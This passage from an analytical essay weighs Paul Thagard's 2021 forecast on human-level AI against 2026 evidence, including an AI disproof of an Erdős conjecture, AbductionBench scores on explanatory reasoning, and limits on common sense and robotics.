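The entry on analogies rests mainly on a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an arrangement with roughly 1% more such pairs for each doubling of the number of points, where Erdős had expected virtually no gain. The Decoder reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, not geometry. Using one field to solve a problem in another is at least close to analogy. But the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out, in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. The model's step from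 one field to the other may therefore have been smaller than it seemed.

Intentional action is hard to assess because a test like OSWorld measures whether a program finishes tasks, not whether it has purposes. A program that works for 40 minutes on a set of customer records is pursuing a goal in some sense, but a user gave it that goal. Thagard says that ChatGPT doesn't even have the goal of being accurate, since it makes up stories as readily as it reports the truth. He also thinks free will isn't needed to explain how a machine acts.

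There is less disagreement about emotions. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie agrees with Thagard that the program has none, and adds that it has no needs or interests of its own. Thagard thinks the lack of emotions has one advantage, which is that it makes computers immune to motivated reasoning, the common human habit of believing what suits one's goals. Lacking a human mechanism can therefore improve a machine's thinking, even though the report card gives it a low mark for the lack.

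### Two readings of the 2021 forecast

If the forecast was about performance, it failed within about two years of publication. Thagard expected the gap between machines and humans to last for centuries, but GPT-4 had already closed large parts of it by the end of 2023. Machines still had many weaknesses then, as they do now, but there was no longer a good reason to expect the rest of the gap to take centuries to close.

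Some researchers think the gap has closed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, who argue that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They want fair comparisons that don't judge machines by their resemblance to humans.

If the forecast required every mechanism on the checklist, including emotion and consciousness, then nothing that happened by December 2026 confirms or refutes it. Five years is a short time in which to test a claim about centuries. Even if someone built a conscious machine, people could still dispute whether it was conscious, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

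The book's wording better fits the requirement that AI have every mechanism. In the preface, Thagard wrote that AI "still falls short of the human capacities for consciousness, emotion, and creativity". A reader of that sentence would not expect him to declare that AI had reached human level just because a program gave good answers.

Yet he withdrew the forecast because of AI's performance. In the draft, he describes the old conclusion as one about "gaps in AI performance" and cites the quality of ChatGPT's answers as evidence against it. He doesn't claim that the program feels or experiences anything. He has changed his mind about only one of the three shortcomings in the preface, creativity, because he now credits ChatGPT with forming creative hypotheses.

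Thagard's retraction goes further than his evidence required. He calls the whole 2021 evaluation obsolete, although by his own account its low marks for emotion and consciousness still stand. Saying that he had always meant a machine with feelings and experiences would have been a weak defense of the book, because a reader in 2021 who used the forecast to plan a career or a law would still have been badly misled about what machines could soon do.

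### Why the checklist misled him

Thagard's newer view that generative AI is a poor model of human minds suggests the best explanation of his error, which is that the models gained many human abilities in a way that his checklist did not cover. Its low marks for human mechanisms fairly described the machines of 2021 but were a poor guide to how long the abilities would take.

Thagard's discussion of time illustrates this. Working out causes requires knowing the order of events. He thinks animals track this with "time cells", which keep track of short intervals, and with memory units that tie an interval to other information, such as a place. ChatGPT has neither. It uses the computer's clock and what it has learned about time from words, yet Thagard finds its causal reasoning impressive. An engineer who first tried to build artificial time cells might have spent years on a part that the machine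 did not need.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a more dramatic case. OpenAI says it came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at that problem.

Some of the models' methods aren't available to a mathematician working alone. Scientific American reports that for one successful proof, OpenAI prompted the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel. Having many agents check one another, as members of a large research group can, is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

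The models did, however, learn from text that people wrote using concepts, rules, analogies and other mental mechanisms. Those mechanisms were essential to the result, even though the models didn't have to contain them. Thagard's forecast could therefore be wrong even if his account of human intelligence is entirely right.

### Scientific reasoning

Thagard's newer expectations have held up much better so far, most clearly in mathematics. In the January draft he said he would not be surprised to see AI surpass almost everyone in science within a few years, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came four months later. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI says this is the first time AI has solved, on its own, a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. The Decoder notes that the wider problem remains open because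 an upper limit known since 1984 is still well above what the new arrangement achieves.

The conjecture had been open for about eight decades, so on this problem AI surpassed all humans, not just almost all. That is strong evidence against any forecast that puts expert mathematical reasoning centuries away. It is weaker evidence about science in general, because a proof is either valid or not, and the question had already been posed. *First Proof*, a test that uses problems from mathematicians' own research, says that most modern research consists of finding out what the question is (cited in a research roundup by Anthropic, 2026).

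The most systematic evidence on explanatory inference, Thagard's specialty, comes from *AbductionBench* (November 2026). It tested eight language models on 50 cases from each of 27 datasets, covering ten fields that included medicine, cybersecurity and scientific discovery. In 21 of the datasets, the model received all the evidence at once. In five it had to ask questions or run tests to get more, and in one it received the evidence in stages.

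The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, averaged 60.0% when it answered directly. It averaged 67.0% with step-by-step reasoning, but that average excludes the interactive and installment tasks, which were the hardest. The smallest model averaged 25.4% when it answered directly and 27.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

The models were much better at recognizing an explanation than at producing one. On ART, a set of everyday stories with a missing link, they chose the right explanation 84.5% of the time on average but wrote an acceptable one only 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, which covers ordinary causes and effects, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%. These results count against the suggestion that the models are better at inventing hypotheses than at choosing between them. They also make ChatGPT's result on Thagard's test of competing theories less impressive, because he supplied the theories and ChatGPT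 only had to choose.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and guessing doesn't help it write an explanation. Another language model also marked the written answers against a reference explanation, so it may have rejected some that were good but different.

Another result is more worrying for scientific reasoning, which requires revising conclusions as new data arrive. The models had to identify who was behind a cyberattack, and they received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 attempts, they named the same culprit at every turn. Only seven attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right final one.

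*AbductionBench* compares models with one another, not with people, so these scores don't show that AI reasons worse than people. The researchers left out datasets that current models had already mastered, which lowers the averages. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, and in multi-turn tasks they turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning. High scores would not have settled the matter either. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Wiring the 'Why'* that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model is really inferring an explanation.

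*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) directly compares the two using ratings of clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness. Its title suggests that neither is better at everything. If so, Thagard's question of when the best scientists will be computer models may have a different answer for each part of a scientist's work.

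### Common sense and open-ended work

Thagard gave AI a few years in his remark about common sense, so it is too early to judge that forecast. On ART's everyday stories, Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the right explanation 94% of the time when it answered directly, an early sign that at least one modest kind of common sense was already within reach. But the model was choosing between explanations that somebody else had written, and open-ended work rarely supplies such options.

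The interactive tasks in *AbductionBench* are more like real work, because the model has to decide what to find out next. The best score on simulated oral exams in medicine was 58%. On Cloud-OpsBench, which requires identifying both the type of fault in a cloud computing system and the faulty component, the best score was 10%, and four of the eight models scored zero. The models' questions also got worse as a case went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions and tests fell from 52% to 25%, though part of the decline is because the harder cases last longest.

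Epoch's trial is good evidence that AI had not reached human level across the whole range of mental work by November 2026. Like Thagard's report card, it covers only one moment, so it doesn't show how far away that level is. It also applied the standards of a specialist research group, which most people would fail to meet even though they have common sense.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing common sense in one respect, because the player must handle something new without training for it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is a real advance, but the games are small and self-contained, and they don't test the everyday knowledge of containers and spills that Gary Marcus finds missing.

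A machine can outdo every mathematician on an old geometry problem and still ask a patient the wrong questions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so a very capable system may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Neither such a failure nor excellent work on one type of task settles whether a system has general intelligence. The failed diagnoses and the mathematics are therefore both relevant, and neither is a good reason to dismiss the other.

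### Robots

Thagard expects generative AI to be combined with robotics soon, but this work had already begun when he wrote the draft. In his notes, he cites a 2024 paper by Sai Vemprala and colleagues on using ChatGPT in robotics. He also reports that xAI was training Grok on data from Tesla cars, which carry several cameras. These examples make it harder to argue that such models can only ever process words.

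Links of this kind show that the two technologies can be combined, but not how well the combination would work in a kitchen or a hospital ward. High scores for using a computer don't show that either, so they don't weaken Thagard's caution about dexterity. Filling in a form on a screen takes no grip or balance, and a program can often undo a wrong click, but it can't undo dropping a pan.
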